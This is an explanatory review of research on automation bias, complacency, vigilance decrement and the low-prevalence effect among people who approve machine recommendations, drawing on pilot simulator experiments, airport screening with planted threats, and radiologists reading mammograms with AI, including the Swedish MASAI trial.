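# Automation bias and fatigue in people who approve machine recommendations at high volume

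## Why people miss errors when they check a machine's work

Many organisations let a machine propose a decision and have a person approve it before it takes effect. For example, an official might sign a benefit refusal that a computer drafted, or a programmer might allow an AI agent to run a command. This arrangement rests on the assumption that the person will notice when the machine is wrong. Psychologists and engineers have tested versions of that assumption since the Second World War, on radar operators and pilots and later on doctors and users of AI, and have found several different ways it fails.

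A reviewer is someone whose approval a recommendation needs before it takes effect. Recommendations arrive one after another and most are sound, so a reviewer who approved them all without reading would still be right most of the time. Careful reading helps only with the few flawed ones, and reviewers can't tell in advance which those are.

### Following the machine, and ignoring it

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking other available evidence. Suppose software recommends refusing a benefit claim because the claimant sent no payslips, but the payslips are in the file. A reviewer who signs the refusal makes a commission error by acting on the machine's wrong advice. Now suppose the software marks suspicious claims for a closer look but leaves a forged one unmarked. A reviewer who therefore approves the forged claim makes an omission error, which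 means missing a problem because the machine did not flag it.

A meta-analysis cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found that wrong advice from clinical software raised the likelihood of a wrong judgement by 26%. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students wrote prescriptions in a simulated system. In simple scenarios, wrong advice raised commission errors by 65.8% and omission errors by 33.3% compared with having no software.

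Automation complacency means checking a machine less closely because it has usually been right. It describes how carefully a person checks over weeks or months, whereas automation bias is about what she does with a particular output. A complacent reviewer may do no harm for a long time, because most of the outputs she fails to check are correct. Researchers disagree on whether the two need separate names, and *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) uses the terms interchangeably.

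A machine's good record encourages complacency, but its false alarms contribute to alert fatigue, the growing habit of dismissing warnings because there are too many or most are irrelevant. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) gives the older engineering terms "misuse", for relying on automation too much, and "disuse", for relying on it too little, often because of false alarms. People may also abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms them, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Making reviewers more suspicious can therefore lead them to rely on the machine too little.

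### Long watches and rare faults

Some failures occur even without machine advice. During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more and more of the blips on their screens as a flight went on, although they were well trained and had good reason to stay alert. The Royal Air Force asked for an investigation, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built the clock test to simulate the radar display in a laboratory. People watched a pointer step round a dial for two hours and reported its rare double steps. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council.

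This fall in detection during a long spell of watching for rare events is called the vigilance decrement. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*). Detection also worsens as events come faster, even when experimenters hold constant the share of events that are targets. This finding is more relevant to a growing queue of files than the effect of time spent watching is.

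The laboratory figures from the clock test are probably a poor guide to how quickly a reviewer's reading of paperwork gets worse. The British psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection declines for signals that appear briefly, but not for signals that stay in view, as a file on a desk does.

Researchers also disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment, divides performance into sensitivity and criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence from a target and the average evidence from a non-target, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the amount of evidence a person wants before reporting a target. A watcher who misses more targets may have become worse at telling them from non-targets, or only more reluctant to report them. Surveys in the 1970s mostly blamed a stricter criterion.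 A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found falling sensitivity in the great majority. Critics later replied that watchers in these tasks raise so few false alarms that the number cannot fall further, so a stricter criterion is calculated as a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate accept that this artefact is real but think it wrong to dismiss sensitivity losses altogether. The dispute matters in practice because changing what a reviewer expects to find might move her criterion, but would do little if she can no longer see the fault.

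People searching for targets, such as flawed items, miss a larger share of them when they are rare. This is called the low-prevalence effect, and it comes from the proportion of flawed items, not the length of the shift. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises the original experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which searchers missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport security staff show the effect too.

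At those miss rates, a person reviewing 1,000 items would miss 35 errors and catch 465 if the machine had made 500 (a 7% miss rate), and would miss 3 and catch 7 if it had made 10 (a 30% miss rate). A more accurate machine therefore still leaves fewer errors in total, even though the reviewer catches far fewer.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) sets out the leading account of why people miss targets more often when they are rare. In this account, searchers have one threshold for calling something a target and another for giving up the search, and they demand more evidence before reporting a target as targets become rarer. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of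 displays, and after a quarter of the displays asked the searchers whether they had been thinking about something else. Mind wandering accounted for most of this effect in most of their analyses.

The role of feedback is unsettled. Caruso and colleagues review some experiments, on road hazards and blood cells, that found the effect only when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. Presumably, people came to expect nothing after being told many times in a row that "nothing there" was correct. Dewis and colleagues found the effect without giving feedback. It is hard to know which result applies to reviewers who seldom hear about the approvals that went wrong.

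### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, gave a single account of complacency and automation bias, which earlier work had mostly treated separately. In their model, both come from how people divide limited attention. Roughly, a reviewer with several tasks would attend to the ones that visibly need doing, because the machine's part of the work seems to be in good order. While the machine is right, nothing bad happens and she has no reason to change. When it is wrong, she either hasn't looked at the contrary evidence or has looked without taking it in. She then makes a commission error if the machine recommended something, or an omission error if it made no recommendation.

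If that is correct, the obvious remedies should help little. In the studies that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, simple practice did not cure complacency, and training and instructions did not prevent automation bias. The bias appeared in experts as well as beginners and in teams as well as individuals.

The claim that complacency occurs only when people have competing tasks is less secure when extended to automation bias. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in people who had only a single task. Romeo and Conti read that review as showing that mental load mattered more, particularly how hard it was to verify the machine's answer. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, cited in the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), people corrected fewer of an AI's errors when correcting took extra effort, which fits this reading. Alberdi et al. (2009)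 had already complained that people turn to "complacency" too readily as an explanation. They thought many such errors arise from complicated decisions under uncertainty, in which people use the computer differently from one case to the next.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish between weak and strong automation bias, which matters when designing a review process. A reviewer with weak bias fails to consult contrary evidence that was within reach, while one with strong bias knows of the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. Making reviewers open the file might fix weak bias, but it would do nothing for strong bias because those reviewers have already read the file.

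To argue that strong automation bias occurs, Jovchevski and colleagues rely partly on an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, both alone and with an AI's help. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts gave up their own answer for the AI's. Twenty-nine of those switches improved the estimate, and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. A sceptic could object that deferring to a generally reliable machine is sensible when one is unsure, and shouldn't be called bias. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that a person's confidence doesn't matter, because trust is well placed only if it matches what the machine can do. They imagine a loan officer who knows that a scoring system was trained on too few gig workers, judges a gig worker creditworthy, and still accepts the system's high-risk label.

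The reply succeeds for the loan officer, who had a specific reason to doubt the system, but it is weaker for the pathologists. The difference between 38 and 29 could be due to chance, and if the machine erred less often, the same habit of deferring to it might do more good than harm. Better evidence comes from a trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues. Among players who had judged their partner very likely to defect, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% cooperated when advice labeled as coming from an AI encouraged it. Advice labeled as coming from a human expert made no significant difference.

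Jovchevski and colleagues do not count errors caused by an unreasonable workload as automation bias. They discuss reports that Israeli analysts using Lavender, a system that listed potential targets in Gaza, sometimes spent only a few seconds on each name before approving it. To the extent that the analysts had no time to verify anything, the researchers call this wrongful use of the system rather than a bias in the analysts. They also exclude compliance driven by fear of sanctions. Doctors who prescribe against the recommendations of a system called NarxCare risk a reputation as overprescribers, or even their licence, and may comply without trusting the software.

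Removing the machine's advice while keeping the same workload and deadline can distinguish automation bias from tiredness and haste. Tired or hurried reviewers will still miss faults of every kind, while biased reviewers will improve specifically on the files where the machine had been wrong. These causes can combine, but evidence on how they do is limited. In Rosbach's experiment, time pressure did not make participants defer to wrong advice more often, but it made the resulting errors larger. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the wider findings on time pressure as inconclusive.

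### What an approval rate leaves out

An institution can calculate a reviewer's approval rate, the share of submitted items the reviewer approves, without running any test, but it is a poor measure of quality. Suppose three reviewers each check the same 1,000 files, 50 of which are flawed. Reviewer A refuses 20 files, all of them flawed, and Reviewer B refuses 20 at random, yet both have an approval rate of 98%. Reviewer C is strict and refuses 200, for an approval rate of 80%.

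| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed files caught | 20 | about 1 | 45 |
| Flawed files let through | 30 | about 49 | 5 |
| Sound files refused | 0 | about 19 | 155 |
| Approval rate | 98% | 98% | 80% |
| Detection rate | 40% | about 2% | 90% |

A and B have the same approval rate, but B stops about 2% of the flawed files and about 2% of the sound ones, which is no better than choosing files at random without reading them. A 98% approval rate also means different things depending on how many files in the pile are flawed. A perfect reviewer would approve 95% of this pile, but 98% of a pile with 20 flawed files. The approval rate of Utah judges for electronic search warrants is hard to interpret for the same reasons.

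The detection rate, the share of flawed items that a reviewer catches, is a much better measure, but it overstates C's performance because it ignores the 155 acceptable files that C wrongly refuses. A reviewer who refused everything would score 100%. *Beyond detection rate* makes a similar criticism of vigilance research, where the detection rate alone doesn't show a person's general readiness to say yes or no. Assessing a reviewer therefore also requires counting wrongful refusals.

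Researchers need to know the right answers to fill in such a table, and for ordinary files they often don't. They can plant faults, as the experiments with flight simulators and airport X-ray images do, or use items that people can check by eye. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public, used items that people could check by eye. It counted automation bias only in easier rounds, when participants could see the correct answer for themselves but switched to the AI's wrong one. It also measured algorithm aversion, to capture excessive doubt as well as excessive trust, but its design could not detect omission errors.

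A good study also has comparable people judge the same items without the machine. If a reviewer misses 30 of 50 faults, the software may have made the reviewer less careful, or the faults may have been hard to see. Only the comparison can distinguish between these explanations. The medical students' prescribing experiment included such a comparison.

A study of whether high volume makes reviewers miss more errors has to vary the number of files each person checks, say 50 a day for some and 500 for others, while keeping the share of flawed files the same. If that share is smaller at higher volumes, the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more errors when errors are rare, could account for the whole fall in detection. The study then couldn't show whether hiring more reviewers would help.

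## Pilots in flight simulators and screeners at airport X-ray machines

In a flight simulator, the experimenter decides when the machine will be wrong and so knows what the person at the controls should have done. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, used a simulator to produce the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss a machine's failures. Forty people each flew four half-hour sessions on a desktop computer. They tracked a target by hand and managed fuel while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed high or stayed low for some people, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

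After about 20 minutes, people using the steady routine were catching far fewer failures than people using the changeable one. Some of the steady routines were consistently poor, so a machine apparently doesn't need to be very good to make people less vigilant. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very well, however reliable the routine was. That is encouraging for reviewers who only review, although half-hour sessions are weak evidence of how people perform after months in the job.

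### The engine fire that wasn't there

Professional pilots have more training than laboratory volunteers and more reason to care. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers reminded them beforehand that five other indicators would help to confirm a real engine fire. When the warning system gave a false fire warning during the flight, virtually all of the pilots shut the engine down anyway.

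On a questionnaire after the flight, the pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They thus rejected one possible defense of shutting it down, which is that a pilot might sensibly act on weak evidence because a real fire left burning is far worse than the loss of one engine.

The pilots also recalled seeing several other indicators that confirmed the fire, and cited them to justify the shutdown, although none of those indicators had been present. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this "phantom memory" and reports that it appeared again in a later study of air crews, published in 2001. She thinks experience can make it worse, because experienced pilots tend to see what they expect to see.

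This matters for any system that relies on reviewers' own accounts of what they checked. A pilot who says "I looked at the other indicators" may be sincere but wrong. Presumably an official who signs a statement that she has considered the whole file could make the same mistake. An automatic log of which documents she opened, and for how long, would be better evidence, though it couldn't show that she took them in. Phantom memory also hinders learning, since people who remember checking have no reason to check more carefully next time.

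Pilots sometimes question what is on the screen if they notice a contradiction and have time to follow it up. In a 2007 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, pilots who met contradictory information took longer to reach a diagnosis, consulted more sources and double-checked more often. Under time pressure, they searched much less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses.

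The hard part is often noticing that something is wrong. In January 1992 an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg flew into a mountain several miles short of the airport. Investigators believe the crew meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but had left the system in a mode where nearly the same setting meant 3,300 feet per minute. The two instructions looked almost alike on the panel, and the computer had given no wrong advice. Mosier argues that cockpit displays in general encourage pilots to glance at data they need to compare step by step.

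### Students with and without an aid

Every pilot in the fire experiment had the same warning system, so the experiment couldn't show whether an automated aid makes people overlook things they would otherwise have seen. Aviation Today mentions another study in which 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, worked with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick on a more controlled comparison, published in 1999.

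*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes how eighty students each flew eight simulated trials of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched a map for points where they had to press a button, and watched four gauges for readings in a red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid was imperfect but the gauges and map were always right.

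The aid was correct on 88 of the 100 events, did not flag six and gave a wrong instruction on the other six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not flag, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students followed the wrong instructions 65% of the time. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

Even so, the aided group did better overall. The average numbers of correct responses were as follows. The unaided group's score on the last six events was calculated by subtraction.

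| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not mention | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid added about 11 correct responses and took away about six. If users' habits stayed the same, it would stop helping overall once it failed on roughly one event in five, with the failures split evenly between missing alerts and wrong instructions. This estimate is rough because people would probably trust such a poor aid less, and it counts all events equally, even though a missed engine fire matters more than a missed map point. Still, the experiment doesn't support the idea that people should work without machines.

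The students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so an inflated opinion of it does not explain their errors. Errors were more common among students who said that the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the task, with a correlation of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. Skitka collected these answers after the session, so some students may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves. The aid did not make the work feel easier or improve the students' joystick tracking.

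### Second crew members, instructions and accountability

Skitka's next experiment tested the obvious remedy of adding a second person. Some of the 144 students flew alone and others in pairs. In the pairs, the second student helped to watch the instruments while working through multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The experiment also compared three kinds of training. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and a second group learned that they had to. A third group had to check as well, but also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with each instruction from the aid.

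The second crew member made no significant difference to either kind of error. Skitka had considered this possibility beforehand, because people often make less effort when they share a task. In one earlier study, people watching for brief flashes in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people watching alone. She also reports that automation bias persisted among professional pilots flying in pairs, although that study had no solo pilots for comparison.

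Neither the order to verify nor the on-screen prompt had a significant effect. Students who were taught about the errors followed 43% of the wrong instructions, compared with 64% in the group told only that they could check and 55% in the group told they must. But 43% is still a high rate for people who had just learned about this exact mistake. The training did not reduce omission errors. This may be because people can become suspicious of a wrong instruction, but to notice a missing one they have to keep watching the gauges when nothing prompts them to.

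In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among students who were made accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In the 1998 experiment, Mosier and colleagues tried to make professional pilots accountable, but this had no significant effect. However, pilots who already felt more accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

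That has at least two possible explanations. Professional pilots already answer for their mistakes, so a researcher's instruction may add little to the responsibility they feel, whereas students in a laboratory feel almost none to begin with. Or careful people may both check more and feel more responsible, in which case feeling responsible wouldn't be what makes them check. What people are accountable for probably matters too, because a reviewer who has to answer for the size of her backlog, rather than for accuracy, has a reason not to open the file.

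### Rare weapons

Baggage screeners have a different problem, which is that targets are rare. The classic experiments on them involve no machine advice, only X-ray images in which weapons almost never appear. In the original experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues used an artificial baggage search and found that misses rose about four-fold as targets became rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites experiments on other tasks with even higher miss rates, in which untrained searchers missed 40% or more of the targets even when up to a tenth of the displays contained one.

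*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) points out that the images in these tasks stay on the screen until the searcher moves on. This makes the tasks more like paperwork than the older vigilance experiments were. Searchers could look for longer, but *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a 2019 review, reports that they look at fewer of the objects in each image when targets are rare.

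In July 2026, Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell a target from a harmless object did not reliably change. The shift was larger when the two target rates being compared were further apart. The direction of the effect is hard to doubt, but the true average may be below 1.8, because smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, which can happen when journals prefer striking results. The team also left out more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons for lack of data.

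Professional experience gives little protection, and Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices. *Individual differences* also cites a miss rate as high as 95% for working baggage screeners. Without a comparison in which weapons are common, nobody can tell how much of that rate was due to the rarity of weapons and how much to good concealment, poor images or haste.

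Most attempts to counter the effect have failed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only one that helped was adding short bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned after each image whether they had been right, but the bursts also produced more false alarms. Other researchers tried showing people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at, which did not help. Video-recording people improved their detection generally but did not change the gap between rare and common targets.

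Two other results are more interesting for anyone designing a review process. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when some targets earned higher rewards than others, although rarity still had the stronger influence. In an experiment by Taylor and colleagues, the effect of rarity disappeared when people had to pick the item that most resembled a target instead of answering yes or no. But this procedure flags something in every bag, and when another team added a second step asking people whether the item they had picked really was a target, the effect returned.

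### Planted threats

Many countries require airports to use threat image projection, which inserts a fake image of a gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately reveals that the threat was artificial. Managers can use the results to measure each screener's detection rate. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard have to take more training.

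Airports use the system mainly for training and monitoring. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) offers laboratory evidence that something like it could also make screeners better at finding real weapons. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the ordinary displays. Adding 50 planted displays, each containing a T and followed by feedback, to 250 ordinary ones made people better at finding the Ts in the ordinary displays. Scattering the planted displays through the session worked about as well as grouping practice displays in the middle. Unlike in Wolfe's experiment, false alarms did not rise.

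A later experiment used eye tracking and a harder display with 32 people. Planted items raised the detection rate from 68% to 76%. People looked first at the objects that resembled the targets the researchers had planted most often, but they did not look at more objects.

The main weakness of this method is that screeners may improve only at finding the kinds of item that are planted. In another experiment, 160 people searched for two targets, a T and an O. The more often the researchers planted one of them, the more people improved at finding it. When the researchers planted only one letter, people got better at finding it but no better at finding the other. An airport that planted only handguns might therefore see its test scores rise while its screeners became no better at spotting explosives. The airport could not detect the problem from those scores, because they count only planted items.

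The number of planted targets also matters. The 50 extra displays in the first experiment made up a sixth of all displays and raised the share containing a target from 10% to 25%. A final experiment suggested that the benefit came more from targets seeming more common than from the feedback. Few checkpoints could interrupt screening for one bag in six. Planting targets at a much lower rate would still measure performance, but there is little reason to expect it to improve performance as much.

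Feedback on planted items has one advantage over feedback on every item. In the results that Caruso and colleagues pooled, feedback after every item was associated with a larger shift towards answering that nothing was there. Threat image projection gives feedback on the planted threats, so screeners aren't repeatedly told that harmless bags were harmless.

A study of breast screening is less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting "catch trials", another name for planted cases, did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each image. Planted cases may still help a single reader, since the study did not compare them with a single unaided reader. But an organisation choosing between planted cases and a second reviewer can't assume that planted cases are the better choice. The evidence on second reviewers is also mixed, as double reading reduced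 the low-prevalence effect in some experiments but not in others.

### From gauges to legal files

A person reading a legal file has some advantages over these pilots and students. The students in Skitka's experiment had ten seconds to respond before the gauges returned to normal, and they were steering with a joystick at the same time. Someone reading a file can go back and reread it. If complacency depends mainly on competing tasks, as the 1993 experiment suggests, a judge with an uninterrupted hour should do much better than a student with a joystick. A judge with 40 files waiting has less of an advantage, because the other files compete for her attention.

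In other ways the simulator task was easier than reviewing legal files. Skitka's students knew that the gauges were always right, so they could check the aid by glancing at another part of the screen. Legal files rarely contain such a reliable reference. A witness statement may be mistaken, and competent lawyers disagree about whether it justifies a search or a refusal of benefit. Checking takes minutes or hours of reading, and the reader may still not know afterwards whether the machine was wrong.

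Mosier distinguishes coherence, meaning that the available information is consistent, from correspondence, meaning that it matches the world. Modern cockpit instruments are so reliable that a pilot who finds them all in agreement can usually trust what they show. A judge can't infer that a file is true because it is consistent. One officer, or one AI system, may have written both the recommendation and the summary of the evidence for it, and then the two will agree whether or not the facts are right.

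In the simulator, an event that the aid failed to report was still visible on a gauge, and in the baggage experiments the weapon was somewhere in the image. But a fact that an applicant omits from a warrant application may not appear anywhere in the papers, in which case neither a more careful reading nor a second reader with the same papers would find it.

The simulator's aid also failed often, as it was silent or wrong on 12 of every 100 events. A good drafting system would presumably make fewer mistakes. Its reviewers would then face both effects at once, deferring to a machine that is usually right while looking for errors that rarely appear.

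## Radiologists reading mammograms with AI

Radiologists who read screening mammograms with AI are in a similar position. Screening programmes invite whole age groups of women for mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, so nearly all the images show no cancer. Radiologists in Germany's programme interpret hundreds of images a week, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Ordinary screening in Sweden finds cancer in about five women per 1,000, rare enough for the low-prevalence effect to matter.

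European programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. If they suspect cancer, the clinic recalls the woman for tests, which reveal any false alarm. Doctors diagnose many of the missed cancers before the next screening, and these are called interval cancers. Researchers can therefore count many of the misses, which is seldom possible when people review paperwork.

### From marks to risk scores

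An earlier generation of software, known as computer-aided detection, marked suspicious areas on the image for the radiologist to consider. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe a study in which clinics that adopted the software found 34% more in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do harm. That increase could have been due to chance, and detection of invasive cancers did not rise. The software also caused more false alarms and higher costs, and they conclude that its use in screening could not be justified.

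Part of the problem was how people responded to the marks. *The message matters* reviews experiments in which people missed fewer cancers when the software marked them correctly, but missed more than they would have without software when it marked the wrong place or nothing at all. The students in Skitka's study made the same kind of omission error when their aid gave no alert.

Newer systems learn from large collections of past cases. The developers of one, Transpara, trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations, including some with cancers that radiologists had overlooked on an earlier mammogram. Transpara marks suspicious areas and scores the whole examination's risk from 1 to 10. In studies of past screenings, the top score group, meant to hold about a tenth of examinations, contained 87–90% of the cancers that radiologists had found and 45% of the interval cancers. Clinics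 can use the score to decide which examinations need more attention.

### Planted wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), tested how radiologists respond when the AI is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings that helps determine what care a woman gets next. Each image came with a category that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI system's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

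| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, rated more than half of the images wrongly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that rated a mammogram as more worrying than it was.

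The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers had no comparison group of radiologists working without AI. The 60-point gap in the first row therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions with any help from right ones. Nobody knows how many of the 12 images the radiologists would have misrated on their own.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, points out that the errors were also far more common than in a clinic. In addition, nothing was at stake for any patient. If inexperienced radiologists behaved the same way with a system that erred on one in 50 images, they would rate about 78% of all images correctly, compared with about 62% when it errs on 12 in 40. But they might defer more to the more accurate system, because frequent errors give an attentive person chances to become suspicious. The experiment can't show whether radiologists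 are better or worse off with AI overall.

A team at the University of Nottingham added the missing comparison between reading with and without AI in July 2026. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten mammogram readers went through 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool, while cameras tracked their eyes. On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their rate of eye fixations on these images fell only slightly, from 0.47 to 0.44 per second, so perhaps many of them saw the cancer and decided it was nothing.

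The same readers did better with AI on the 14 healthy cases where the tool raised a false alarm, clearing 39% of them compared with 21% without it. The tool displayed any area that scored at least 10 out of 100, so a low score on an odd-looking spot may have reassured readers. On one healthy mammogram, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when working alone. Only two did so with the AI, although it had marked three areas, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Both results would make sense if the AI made readers demand more evidence before recalling a woman. However, this was a small pilot study, and the researchers had deliberately filled the set with the tool's errors, including 14 missed cancers out of 40.

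Experience seems to protect people more in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries on brain scans. When the AI gave false alarms, inexperienced readers rated 7 of 30 readings as unremarkable, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable in both conditions.

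Some of this deference may have little to do with the advice coming from a machine. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or from a human expert. But in the trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues, only the AI label made a difference. Doctors may accept advice from any source when they find a case hard.

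Dratsch suggested that showing how confident the system is, teaching people how it reasons and making them feel accountable could all help. Evidence on teaching is limited. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, all 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, but those given deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those given unaltered ones. The training may still have reduced the harm, since the trial included no untrained doctors for comparison.

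### The Swedish trial

The best evidence on radiologists using AI in ordinary work comes from MASAI, a trial in the Swedish screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with the AI software Transpara. In the AI group, Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also flagged roughly the top 1% of mammograms as extra high risk, and the radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the flag was obviously wrong.

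*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers, false alarms and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) completed the results by adding the interval cancers. The detection rate in the table counts interval cancers as misses.

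| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Detection rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The researchers had also set out to check that AI would not raise the number of interval cancers by more than 20%. The results were consistent with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial met its safety criterion but did not show a reduction.

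The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would presumably have surfaced after the two-year follow-up, or in some cases never. The detection rate includes both cancers whose early discovery may save a life and harmless ones whose discovery leads to needless treatment. Hernström and colleagues found, somewhat reassuringly, that 53 of the 76 were invasive and that the AI group had no more low-grade in situ cancers than the other group. But the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

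Detection results from studies elsewhere are mostly similar, although none of those studies has the same design. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that cancers found per 1,000 screenings rose from 7.0 to 8.2 in Denmark's national programme after it adopted AI, while false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In a German study of 463,094 women, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, with similar recall rates. Neither study was randomised, so differences between the groups of women or the radiologists may explain part of the gain.

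### How fewer readings found more cancers

Each woman's mammogram received about 2.1 readings in the standard group and 1.2 in the AI group. The difference came almost entirely from dropping the second reading where cancer was unlikely. Lång and colleagues broke down the AI group's results by risk score for the first 80,000 women in the trial.

| Risk score | Radiologists per mammogram | Mammograms | Cancers found | Rate |
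|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 1 in 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 1 in 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 1 in 14 |

The low-scoring mammograms contained very few cancers for a second radiologist to find. Lång and colleagues cite an estimate that double reading normally finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. If every mammogram had been read only once, radiologists might therefore have missed about 18 more cancers among these roughly 40,000 women. The trial kept double reading for the mammograms that contained most of the cancers.

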